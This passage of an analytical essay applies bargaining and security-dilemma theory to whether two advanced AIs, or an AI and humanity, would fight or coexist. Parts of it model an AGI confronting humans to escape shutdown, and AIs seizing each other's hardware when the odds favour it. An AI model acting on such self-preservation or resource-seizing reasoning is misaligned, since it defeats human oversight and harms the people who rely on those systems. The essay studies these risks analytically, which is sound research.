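Half of one's resources is a lot to devote to defence, but the threshold depends heavily on how useful the captured machines would be. Conquered people may resist and produce little for the conqueror, whereas a processor that has been simulating climates can search for primes as well as any other. If captured machines were worth as much to the winner as its own (λ = 1), the threshold at even odds would fall from 52 to 17 per cent.

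Coe argues that the cost of containing Saddam Hussein's Iraq explains the American invasion of 2003 better than the standard accounts do. He also argues that outsiders can make a stalemate expensive for both parties by imposing sanctions or promising rewards, and he thinks this happened in the civil conflicts within Iraq after the Gulf War of 1990–91. A developer that rewarded whichever of two AIs won could have the same effect without intending any conflict.

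Coe argues that the two sides stay armed, despite the expense, because they lack information about each other or cannot trust each other's promises. The same two obstacles block other settlements. A peace without an agreement leaves these obstacles in place, so the two sides bear the expense of staying armed, and they fight if war would be less expensive.

Bressler and colleagues find that the parties are worst off when neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Extra arms then do the most to improve a side's odds, so both sides spend heavily, and any war is long and destructive. Everyone is best off when defence has a large advantage, because a few arms are enough to deter attack. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but short, and the parties can be better off than when neither has the advantage. That improvement doesn't help neutral coexistence, because it comes from one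 side eliminating the other. Bressler and colleagues add that leaders have often overestimated the power of attack. Iraq, for instance, expected a quick war when it invaded Iran in 1980, but the invasion led to years of attrition.

### The security dilemma

So far, each side has known exactly what the other wants and can do. In practice, one side's defences can look like preparations for an attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering anyone else. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and that navy could also raid any other country's coast and cut off its trade.

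Jervis compares the problem to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best if they all go after the stag, but each will chase a rabbit instead if he expects someone else to leave. Suppose that two AIs each get 10 if neither builds offensive tools and 5 if both do. If only one builds them, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both do best if neither builds them, but an AI will stay unarmed only if it thinks the other is at least 71 per cent likely to do so. If being the only unarmed side were worth 4 instead of 0, a probability of one third would be enough.

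Jervis considered this fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours on every side and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. An AI with backups that its rival could not reach would be more like Britain. Losing a data centre would set back its work without ending it, so it could let an ambiguous move pass. But Jervis warned that invulnerability helps only if it is passive. If a state is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbours, they know that it can also exploit them.

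In Jervis's account, the severity of the dilemma depends largely on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether observers can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. When attack has the advantage and the preparations look alike, even a state that wants only safety has to arm itself as an aggressor would. When defence has the advantage and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart in software. Two AIs may well run the same operating system, and either could use a program that finds flaws in it to repair its own machines or to break into the other's. Backups and stricter access rules are easier to recognise as defensive, since they give an AI no new way into anyone else's machines.

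Besides misunderstanding each other, the two sides may also fail to consider that both could hold back. Jervis reprints a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum ranks the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and it recommends building. It never mentions the possibility that neither would build.

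### Whether two sides that want only safety would fight

Political scientists disagree about whether the security dilemma can cause a war by itself. John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, set out in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), assumes that great powers have no authority above them, can always do each other some harm, and can never be certain of each other's intentions. Under these conditions, a state is safest when it is far stronger than its rivals. Mearsheimer concludes that even states that want only to survive will compete for power and attack when the odds are good enough.

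Andrew Kydd had argued the opposite in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997). If all states want only security, and all of them know it, none has anything to fear. Two such states can fight only if at least one mistakes the other for an aggressor, and Kydd thought they could usually avoid the mistake. A state that wants only security can show this by accepting limits on its offensive forces or leaving weak neighbours alone. These steps barely hinder its aims, but an aggressor that took them would have to give up much of what it wanted. If Kydd is right, most wars involve at least one real aggressor.

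Both positions are consistent with the stag hunt. In the example, Kydd's states can raise their confidence in each other above 71 per cent, while Mearsheimer's either cannot or dare not rely on that confidence. Mearsheimer's best point is that a state may learn what its neighbour wants this year and still not know what it will want in ten years. Jervis said much the same about new leaders and changing values. But this uncertainty is a matter of degree, and it does not follow that seeking more power is always the safest response, since that gives the neighbour a reason to do the same. Kydd seems to me more convincing about states that want only safety.

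Kydd's argument covers only part of the problem, because the prime finder would gain from the climate modeller's processors even if it had nothing to fear. The argument fits an AI that wanted a thousand primes and then only to be left in peace. Perfect knowledge of each other's motives would not stop the loop in Fearon's model, because spending on arms, rather than a misunderstanding, makes the status quo less attractive. Fearon contrasts his model with the security dilemma for this reason.

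### The holder keeps it

Rivals can also avoid fighting by following a convention about who gives way. The standard model is the hawk-dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith developed in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death. Two players meet over a prize worth 4. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk and shares with another dove. If two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win the prize or to lose 6 from an injury, so each gets (4 − 6)/2 = −1 on average.

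| | The other plays hawk | The other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from playing hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Payoff from playing dove** | 0 | 2 |

If the players cannot tell their roles apart, the stable outcome is for each to play hawk two thirds of the time and dove the rest. Hawk then earns 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 4 = 0.67, and dove earns 1/3 × 2 = 0.67, so neither player gains by changing. They fight in four out of nine meetings.

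Now suppose one player already holds the prize when the other arrives, and both follow the rule that the holder keeps it. The holder plays hawk and gets 4, while the intruder plays dove and gets nothing. They never fight, and if each is the holder half the time, each averages 2, three times as much as before.

The rule is stable even though neither player cares about the other. An intruder that fought would meet a holder ready to fight back and get −1 instead of 0, and a holder that offered to share would get 2 instead of 4. The intruder holds back only because of the harm an injury would do. If the prize were worth 8, a fight would be worth (8 − 6)/2 = 1 to each side, and the intruder would attack.

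This arrangement doesn't have to be fair either. An AI that arrived after others had occupied all the machines would always be the intruder and would always get 0. It would prefer the mixture, which would give it 0.67, but could not bring it about alone, because fighting a determined holder would give it −1. With these payoffs, the reverse rule, that the holder always gives way, is just as stable. In data centres it would be wasteful, because the machines would change hands at every meeting and each new occupant would have to set up its work again.

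The rule depends on both sides agreeing about who holds the prize. Suppose that in a fraction *u* of meetings both believe they hold it. They then fight and get −1 each, so the average payoff falls from 2 to 2 − 3*u*. At *u* = 0.3, each averages 1.1. At *u* = 4/9, they do no better than in the mixture without any rule. Yet a player that believes it is the holder still does better by fighting than by sharing as long as *u* is below one half. Two AIs could therefore keep fighting in almost half their meetings, each defending what it believes is its own, and neither would gain by giving way alone.

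The game also obscures a problem with the holder's threat. Once the intruder has attacked, the holder gets −1 by fighting and 0 by giving way, so an intruder that could attack first and make its determination obvious might take the prize. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) studies this problem by modeling war as a series of battles. Each battle uses up resources and may cause one side to collapse, and the parties can negotiate between battles. Because both would like to stop early, neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. The attacker therefore expects a short war that uses up few resources, and deterrence fails.

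In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, fighting eventually makes the threats credible again, because it destroys so much that further attacks would gain little. By then both sides may be worse off than if they had given up the whole prize at the start. A holder can avoid the problem with a defence that does not depend on a decision made after the attack, such as a locked door, which keeps an intruder out whether or not the owner would fight.

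### What a border between programs could be

Computers have many such locks. *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models* describes computer security as an attempt to create a self-enforcing subset of law. An access control list records who may read, change or run something, and the system refuses everyone else. A capability works more like a key. A program that has one can use a particular resource and may be able to pass the key on. Neither mechanism depends on familiarity or goodwill between programs, and a process can keep away from a locked file without any information about who locked it.

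These permissions make it fairly clear who holds what, but someone has to administer them. If a human operator or a third program controls the access list, peace between the two AIs depends on that party as well as on their own incentives. If one AI gains control of the list, it dominates the other because it can lock the other out of everything.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, proposed a more general idea in a 2022 series of posts on boundaries. Critch compares a boundary to a membrane that separates a system from its surroundings, as skin does for a person or a firewall for a computer network. The formal version divides the world into a system's interior, its environment, and a boundary between them. One part of the boundary takes in influences from outside, and another part acts on the outside. The boundary is intact to the extent that the environment affects the interior only through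 the first part and the interior affects the environment only through the second. One can measure a breach by how much knowing the environment's present state helps predict the interior's state a moment later, beyond what one could predict from the present states of the interior and the boundary.

This definition could help two AIs identify the same border without agreeing on a theory of ownership. Critch also suggests that boundaries can define the no-deal outcome in a bargain, in which each party stays on its own side. But the definition doesn't establish what a system is entitled to. If the prime finder seized half of the climate modeller's processors and built a firewall around them, its new boundary could be as sound as the old one. The definition would also miss some attacks, such as a malicious message sent through the climate modeller's ordinary input channel or a cut in its electricity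 supply, because both cross the boundary at the proper place.

The rule that whoever holds a resource keeps it works well for processors, because two programs cannot use the same processing time and a log can record which one is using it. The rule is less clear for idle processors. If the prime finder leaves some unused at night, the climate modeller may regard them as free, and both may claim them in the morning. The rule works badly for data, because an intruder can copy a file without taking it from the holder. The holder still loses secrecy, which matters if the file contains its passwords or describes its defences. The two AIs would need separate rules for reading data and for changing or deleting it.

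The AIs' ability to copy themselves also makes it harder to divide hardware between them. Giving every program an equal share of the machines would reward whichever AI copied itself most often, and giving each machine to its first occupant would reward whichever spread fastest. A border would avoid both incentives only if it enclosed a fixed amount of hardware, however many copies ran inside it.

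## Whether advanced AIs could trust each other to keep the peace

A border between two AIs keeps the peace only as long as each expects the other to respect it. Clifton traces nearly all costly conflict between rational agents to private information, an inability to make binding promises, or a failure to settle on compatible demands. Advanced AIs may be able to share information and bind themselves in ways no government can, but those abilities would help much less with incompatible demands.

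In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) used Fearon's bargaining model to argue that much of what keeps human rivals at peace could be missing between AI and humanity. He considers AIs roughly as powerful as people, since much stronger ones would have little need to bargain. Some of his reasons depend on differences between people and machines, so they apply weakly or not at all to two AIs.

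### Knowing what the other side could do

Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about who would win a war. Nobody knows how to turn a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly outside their training conditions, and there are no past wars between AIs and humans to learn from. The same problems would make it harder for the prime finder, A, and the climate modeller, B, to judge each other.

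His other reasons do not apply to two AIs. People cannot easily predict how weapons made for human bodies would work against machines, or what would happen when one side makes decisions in nanoseconds. They may also regard AIs as docile tools and put their own chance of winning at 100 per cent. Two AIs would run on similar hardware at similar speeds, and neither has an obvious reason to think the other is docile or certain to lose.

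Goldstein also thinks that AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Two copies of one model probably would not, but AIs from separate developers might. Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that a trained system's initial assumptions can depend on the random numbers it started from or the opponents it met in training. One AI may then mistake another's sincere threat for a bluff.

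Unlike a state, an AI could copy itself and let its rival examine the copy. If an AI can prove its strength this way, that can be enough for the rival to learn it, even if the AI offers no proof. Suppose B's chance of beating A in a fight is 30, 40 or 50 per cent, and B can prove which. If it is 50, B proves it, because A would otherwise offer less in a settlement. A silent B must then have a chance of 30 or 40 per cent, so if the figure is 40, B gains by proving that too. B stays silent only if its chance is 30 per cent, so A can infer the figure from B's silence.

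This reasoning fails if the proof exposes something A could exploit, such as a flaw in B's defences. Clifton suggests that the copies could inspect each other and send back only what the two AIs need to reach a bargain. Alternatively, B could reveal everything if A first bound itself not to use what it learned about B's technology. Clifton draws here on DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, which shows that agents that can both disclose and commit conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available, meaning that no other outcome would make them all better off.

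Existing hardware might let two rival AIs compare their strength without revealing their defences to each other. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) considers an inventor who won't describe an idea to a buyer, because the buyer could take it without paying. It proposes that AI agents negotiate for both inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that hides its data from everyone outside, and that only the agreed result comes out. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that instances of a language model could check each other's reasoning for leaks and commit to forgetting what they had seen. Each rival AI could send a delegate into such an environment with a full description of its defences, and the delegates would bring out only an agreed estimate of each side's chance of victory.

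B could send an outdated copy of itself as its delegate or leave out a second data centre, and the secure processor would not detect this weakness in the disclosure. Clifton raises a version of this problem, in which a party may be unable to verify that its rival has disclosed its actual private information.

Some facts may also be too complicated to disclose. Clifton notes that computationally intensive simulations may be the only way to find out how willing a very complex party is to fight. Similarly, *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* cites results showing that finding the best plan under incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long. But these results concern the worst case, and an AI that wanted its rival's trust could redesign the part of itself that decides about war so that it is easy to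 check.

### Promises between parties that keep growing

Goldstein's second worry is that AIs will gain power quickly. They improve with more data and computing power, some of their abilities appear suddenly, and they may eventually improve themselves. Humanity would be the declining side, so it would have the incentive to attack early that Fearon described.

Between two AIs, rapid growth is dangerous only if it is uneven. Suppose A and B start with equal computing power, and each one's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total. If both double their power, the odds stay even. If only B does, A's chance falls from 50 to 33 per cent. In the earlier example, a plant yields 1 unit per period, the discount factor is 0.9 and A loses 1 unit by fighting. Attacking at once is worth 4 to A, while peace is worth 3.1 if B will dictate terms once it is stronger, so A attacks. If B could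 commit to leaving A as much as possible, peace would be worth 4.9 and A would not attack. Self-improvement makes such shifts more likely if the AI that is ahead also improves faster.

B could remove this reason to attack by making a binding promise to compensate A or to avoid growing much stronger. But a one-sided promise is not always enough. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that in the Prisoner's Dilemma no commitment by one player alone leads to mutual cooperation, because the other player still does better by betraying. A conditional commitment can work, such as "I will leave your machines alone if and only if you have bound yourself to this same rule," because a player that betrays the other then loses the other's restraint. According to a theorem that Clifton cites, players with no private information can use such commitments and a shared lottery to reach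 any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* warns that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Even when agents can read each other's code, good conduct isn't guaranteed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games by submitting programs that the other players could read. Some of their strategies were cooperative and others were deceptive.

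*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to bind an agent without looking inside it. The parties write their agreement as precise conditions that must hold at every moment. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock and must supply a mathematical proof that each action keeps to the conditions. The Airlock blocks the action if the proof fails. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, while the Airlock only has to check it, which is easy. In the paper's example, a travel agency's AI books a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros. When it tries to book a partner hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no qualifying rating, the booking does not go through. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious.

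For A and B, one condition might be that neither ever draws more than 50 megawatts. The guarantee depends on the Airlock being the agent's only route to whatever the contract protects. That may be realistic for an AI travel agent running on someone else's server. An AI that controlled its own data centre could attack by routes the Airlock did not cover, and a very capable one might break into the Airlock itself. Ciliberto and colleagues have so far worked out the construction for one agent under one contract. This kind of peace would also depend on whoever maintained the Airlock, much as a peace based on permissions depends on whoever controls the access list.

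A successor built to carry out a treaty could enforce terms where no outside gatekeeper could. The two AIs could remain separate and neutral if the successor only guarded the border, but they would have merged if it ran all the machines on behalf of both.

All these remedies take time to develop, and Clifton thinks the early period of advanced AI may be the most dangerous. AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict well before they can examine an opponent's workings or design a reliable successor. During that period, they would be little better than people at solving these problems. Even an AI that knew how to build a more transparent successor might put it off, since the effort could let a rival get ahead.

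Partial progress toward credible commitments might even make matters worse. Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make such commitments "dual-use" because it creates new risks as well as reducing old ones. An AI that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Clifton worries that a slightly better ability to commit would encourage more threats before it was good enough to secure peace.

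### Recognising the same line

Rivals also need to agree on where restraint begins and ends, often without discussing it. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it. For example, a shoreline can limit a war because an attack across water is unmistakable, while advancing another mile on land is only a matter of degree.

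Goldstein treats the choice between a limited and an unlimited war as another stag hunt. With his payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. He fears that AIs and humans could not reach that level of confidence because they have too little in common. For example, AIs may have no civilians or cities, so humans could not offer to spare an AI's cities in return for the AI sparing theirs.

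Two AIs would be much more alike. Both have processors, backups and power supplies, and each could answer the loss of a server by disabling one of the other's. This part of Goldstein's argument is therefore much weaker for them, but two of his observations still apply. AIs would have no history of wars in which both sides had respected certain limits. Distance would also do less to separate rivals, because armies become weaker the further they go from home, but an attack over a network need not.

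The wall of a building would probably be a better border than a share of processing time, because any crossing would be obvious. It would also help if the two AIs were similar. Goldstein suggests giving AIs very different architectures to make it harder for them to unite against humanity. Those differences would also make it harder for them to recognise a common border.

### Demands that do not fit together

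Suppose two AIs each know how strong the other is and can make promises they cannot break. They may still fight, because they may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes a simple case in which two AIs can each build a successor that will insist on 60 per cent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has.

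This need not be a mistake. Suppose each AI gets the share it demands if the two demands add up to no more than 100 per cent. Otherwise both have bound themselves to fight, and a fight is worth 0.2 of the plant to each. A expects B to demand either 40 or 50 per cent. If A demands 50, it gets 0.5 in either case. If A demands 60, it gets 0.6 when B demands 40 and 0.2 when B demands 50. Demanding 60 is therefore better on average if B is more than 75 per cent likely to demand 40. If B reasons the same way about A, both demand 60 and each ends up with 0.2. If a fight were less destructive and worth 0.4 to each, demanding 60 would be better on average whenever the other side was more than 50 per cent likely to demand 40.

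More reliable commitments would not help here. If the successors could change their minds, they could lower their demands once they saw the problem.

Different ideas of fairness can produce the same clash. If A owns 60 per cent of the processors, it may consider 60 per cent of the electricity fair, while B considers an equal split fair. Each may be committed to rejecting anything less, perhaps to avoid exploitation. Torges points out that ideas of fairness also differ between human cultures. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Average offers ranged from 42 to 48 per cent among Western students and from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies.

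More intelligence does not settle which rule is right, and Torges argues that choosing a rule is itself a bargaining problem because each rule favours one side. Developers might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which one would favour their own system. They could also build one joint system, but that would replace coexistence with a merger.

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a more general account of how such clashes arise. In this model, each AI chooses a program to bargain for it, and the program can respond to information about the other AI's program. For example, one program demands everything if it can prove that the rival's program would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Before bargaining starts, an AI can commit to some features of its program, learn about its rival, deliberately avoid learning about it, or take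 time to prepare. Bargaining begins once each AI knows which program the other has committed to.

DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why B might refuse to read A's program before choosing its own, even though reading it could help B avoid a clash. A could write its program to demand 50 per cent from a rival that has not read it and 70 per cent from one that has, since a rival that reads it is probably trying to avoid a fight. Reading it would then leave B with 30 per cent, or 0.3. If B demands half without reading A's program, it gets 0.5 when the demands are compatible and 0.2 when they are not. This is the better choice if B thinks the chance of compatible demands is above one third.

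B could instead submit a program that lowers its demand whenever it detects a clash, but this gives A the same incentive to demand more. Two AIs that reasoned exactly the same way could each expect the other to make the same choice. DiGiovanni thinks sharing a general theory of rational choice would not make two AIs similar enough for this, because they could still describe the situation differently or notice different evidence.

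One objection is that highly intelligent AIs would predict each other well. DiGiovanni replies that an AI would have to extrapolate from its rival's past decisions, which the rival may have made when the stakes were lower and its beliefs were different. This shows that intelligence does not guarantee compatible demands, but DiGiovanni does not claim that a clash is inevitable or even rational, and does not estimate how often clashes would happen. The model also leaves out private information, reputation and the choices of human developers.

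AIs that fail to reach a deal can still avoid war. In DiGiovanni's model, each AI also commits to what it will do if their demands are incompatible, and it may choose to leave the disputed resource alone. If A and B both chose this and kept their present machines, a failed negotiation would return them to neutral coexistence, and they would lose only the benefits of a deal. The danger is that an AI might threaten to fight in order to get better terms, though an AI content with its present share has less reason to do so.

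Clifton suggests adding fallbacks to each commitment. If the initial demands are incompatible, the AIs would try a second bargaining procedure, then a third, and so on. This would help only if both had adopted compatible fallbacks before the dispute.

### A theorem against neutral AIs

*Formal Analysis* appears to rule out peace even with an AI that gains nothing by fighting. Its model has one AGI and one human authority. The AGI receives a reward *r* in each period and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. As long as it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability *p* in each period. It can instead confront them, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown permanently, but costs *C* and the current period's reward. The net gain from confrontation is

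*G* = [γ*r*/(1 − γ) − *C*] − *r*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

According to the theorem, peace can be stable only if *G* is negative. If *G* is positive, the AGI attacks. If *G* is zero, the AGI is neutral about attacking, and humans strike first because they cannot count on its restraint. "Neutral" here means that the gains and losses from attacking are equal, not that the AGI bears no ill will. An AI without ill will could have a *G* far above or below zero.

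The theorem does not hold when *G* is exactly zero. In the game, humans choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down first, and the AGI chooses between cooperating and fighting. If humans trust it, an indifferent AGI loses nothing by cooperating. If the AGI cooperates, humans do best by trusting it. Neither side can gain by changing its choice alone, so peace is an equilibrium.

This peace is fragile, however. Suppose trusting the AGI is worth 10 to the humans if it cooperates and −100 if it attacks, while striking first is worth 4 either way. The humans will trust the AGI only if the chance of an attack is below about 5.5 per cent, and an AGI that is indifferent between cooperating and attacking has no incentive to keep it that low. The theorem is therefore right that peace is more secure when each side would lose by attacking.

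A more serious problem is that *p*, the risk of shutdown, stays the same whatever the humans choose. If they trusted the AGI, they would have little reason to shut it down. When *p* is zero, *G* equals −*C* − *r*, which is negative for any AGI with a positive reward, however much its goals conflict with human ones. With γ = 0.99, *r* = 1 and *C* = 1, *G* is about 48 if the risk of shutdown is 1 per cent and −2 if there is none. The AGI in this model attacks only to escape shutdown, so a credible promise to leave it running would give it a reason to keep the peace. The promise would have to be very reliable, because with these numbers the AGI prefers to attack once the risk is above about 0.02 per cent per period, or 0.27 per cent if *C* is 20.

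Two AIs would have a further motive to attack each other, because the winner could use the loser's machines. If those machines added *g* to A's reward in every later period, A's gain from attacking a rival that posed no threat would be γ*g*/(1 − γ) − *C* − *r*. For A to attack, the machines would have to raise its reward by just over 2 per cent if *C* = 1, or by about 21 per cent if *C* = 20. Mutual reassurance may therefore be enough to keep the peace between AIs that want only to keep running, but not between AIs with open-ended goals.

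The game also leaves out bargaining. Neither side can make an offer, hand anything over or accept a limit on its power. When *G* is about 48, the humans could make cooperation the better choice for the AGI by giving it an extra 0.96 per period for as long as it cooperated, nearly doubling its reward. Whether they would do so depends on how much they would lose in a confrontation. Fearon's bargaining range exists even if A is certain to win, but the settlement would then leave B with no more than A would lose by fighting. Such a settlement would be peaceful, but the two AIs would hardly be leaving each other alone.

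The theorem thus describes parties that cannot negotiate or credibly promise not to attack. It doesn't show that an AI without a built-in preference for peace will always end up in conflict, since strong defences, compensation or a binding promise can also make attacking unattractive. *Formal Analysis* extends the conclusion to several AGIs only by conjecturing that a single one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise them all.

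### Making a failed bargain less destructive

Another approach is to limit the damage if bargaining fails. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. For example, the AIs could make the same demands as they otherwise would, but accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting if bargaining fails.

A second version gives an AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from its original goals. Suppose A threatens to wreck B's cooling pumps unless B gives up 10 megawatts, and carrying out the threat would use 5 units of A's computing. B could build a successor that minds A wasting 5 units of computing as much as it minds losing the pumps. A could then threaten to waste the computing instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the successor refused and A carried out the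 threat, the pumps would keep running. This works only if A believes that the successor really cares about the waste. If the successor cared slightly more about the waste than about the pumps, A would have a reason to threaten the waste instead of the pumps.

An AI may still decline such an arrangement. DiGiovanni's agenda points out that a rival may demand more if it expects a failed negotiation to do less harm, and that the two sides may insist on different improvements. Existing proofs that agents would choose these arrangements depend on assumptions about what the agents believe and how well each can verify what the other would have done in different circumstances.

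In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. A third version contained a threat that the model had no reason to care about. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured how closely the rate of giving in to the surrogate threat matched the original model's rate of giving in to the ordinary threat.

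They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one;
- fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, to make the model respond to both threats in the same way;
- a three-step procedure in which the model detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and answered the translation in a fresh context with no mention of surrogate goals;
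- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step procedure came close, and the simple prompt did much worse. The three-step procedure had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues checked these partly with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The procedure changed the models' choices in these scenarios by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models and more than 10 for the simple prompt when the models answered without written reasoning. GPT-3.5 was one exception, because it refused to translate threats so often that the procedure gave usable results in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

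The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones might do better with a simple prompt. The task was also easier than real bargaining, because every surrogate threat had an obvious counterpart and the model could only give in or refuse. Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the prompts beforehand, because some models never gave in to threats and others gave in even to pointless ones. No rival took part in the scenarios, so the results do not show whether an opponent would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

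## Whether their goals would let AIs stay neutral

In most of the examples so far, the prime finder and the climate modeller have valued each extra megawatt as much as the last, but real goals need not work like that. Two equally strong AIs with the same share of the data centre may choose differently between peace and war because one has much less use for a larger share.

### How much a larger share is worth

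Suppose an AI holds half of all resources and has an even chance of winning a fight with a rival for the whole. The fight would destroy a fifth of the total, leaving the winner with the remaining 0.8. If value rises in proportion to resources, peace is worth 0.5 to the AI and a fight is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If value rises with the square root of resources, so that four times the resources are only twice as good, peace is worth √0.5 = 0.71 and a fight is worth 0.5 × √0.8 = 0.45. Either AI does better by keeping the peace, but the one with diminishing returns loses much more by fighting. An AI whose goal requires three quarters of all resources gets nothing from peace and 0.5 from a fight, so it attacks.

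| What the AI values | Value of peace | Value of a fight at even odds | Attacks if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources, in proportion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 62.5% |
| The square root of its resources | 0.71 | 0.45 | 79% |
| Having at least three quarters | 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Having at least a quarter | 1 | 0.5 | 100% (never attacks) |

The AI that needs three quarters of the resources is dangerous only because the 0.8 left after a fight is still enough for it. If a fight destroyed more than a quarter of the resources, even winning would leave it with too little.

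Both AIs in the running example have open-ended goals, but extra computing helps one more than the other. Prime numbers thin out slowly, so twice the computing finds almost twice as many. A climate simulation is harder to improve. Halving the grid spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and if the time steps must also be half as long, the work grows sixteenfold. If the climate-modelling AI values its simulation in proportion to the fineness of the grid, that value rises with the fourth root of its computing. It would then attack only if its chance of winning were above 89 per cent.

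A goal of this kind makes war less likely, but it also makes the AI easier to exploit. With even odds of winning, the prime finder would fight rather than accept less than 40 per cent of the resources, while the climate modeller would accept as little as 5 per cent. A rival that knew this could take machine after machine without meeting resistance. To keep its half, the modeller would need to secure its machines well or bind itself to fight over losses it would otherwise accept.

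### Goals that are cheap to satisfy

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the drive for resources is less threatening when an AI might win a conflict but cannot be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win and has less reason to fight, because it must weigh cooperation against the possibility of failure. He suggested building systems whose demands people could meet with few resources. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*.

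*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk by Salamon on joint work with Shulman, gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a certain genome, up to a limit of *n*. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, since a trillionth is enough to make *n* copies. If making *n* copies would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the gamble.

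Salamon thinks the gamble may lose its appeal again if *n* is far larger still. Nearly all the value the AI hopes for might then depend on a tiny chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. The AI would want to run experiments to discover such physics, but owning twice as much of the universe would not make it twice as likely to succeed. On this argument, even a very greedy AI could have diminishing returns to ordinary resources. The argument is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that an AI with an open-ended goal values resources in proportion to their amount.

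Salamon mainly argues that parties with diminishing returns gain by splitting the universe instead of flipping a coin for it. Two AIs that each hold half already get this gain by leaving each other alone, without exchanging anything.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the idea in detail for AI and humanity. It recommends training AIs to value wealth *w*, in dollars, roughly according to

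*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

which rises quickly at first and then levels off just below 1. Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe and otherwise ends up with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will pay it as promised. A promise of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, because 0.51 × *u*(394) is slightly more than 0.5, and even the whole universe cannot be worth more than 1.

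The same calculation applies to two AIs, and it has the same main weakness. An AI that already has nearly everything it can use will prefer whichever course is more likely to let it keep what it has. Suppose peace carries a 1 per cent risk each year that the rival will destroy it, and that a single fight, which it would win 90 per cent of the time, would end the danger for good. Its chance of surviving peace is 90.4 per cent over ten years and 89.5 per cent over eleven, so it does better to attack if it wants to survive for eleven years or more. If it would win only half the time, attacking becomes the better choice only if it looks at least 69 years ahead. An AI with modest needs can therefore be expected to leave a rival alone only if it is secure against that rival.

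Extreme satiability has another drawback. Forethought warns that an AI whose value levels off too early would rather steal $10 with near certainty than earn $394 with a 51 per cent chance. It would not threaten the data centre as a whole, but it might keep taking a neighbour's idle processors.

The number of copies of an AI also matters. Forethought distinguishes AIs that care equally about resources held by any of their copies from AIs in which each copy cares only about its own resources. In the second case, if each copy is satisfied with one processor, a thousand copies want a thousand processors. Such an AI could therefore need more and more hardware as it spread, even though each copy wanted little.

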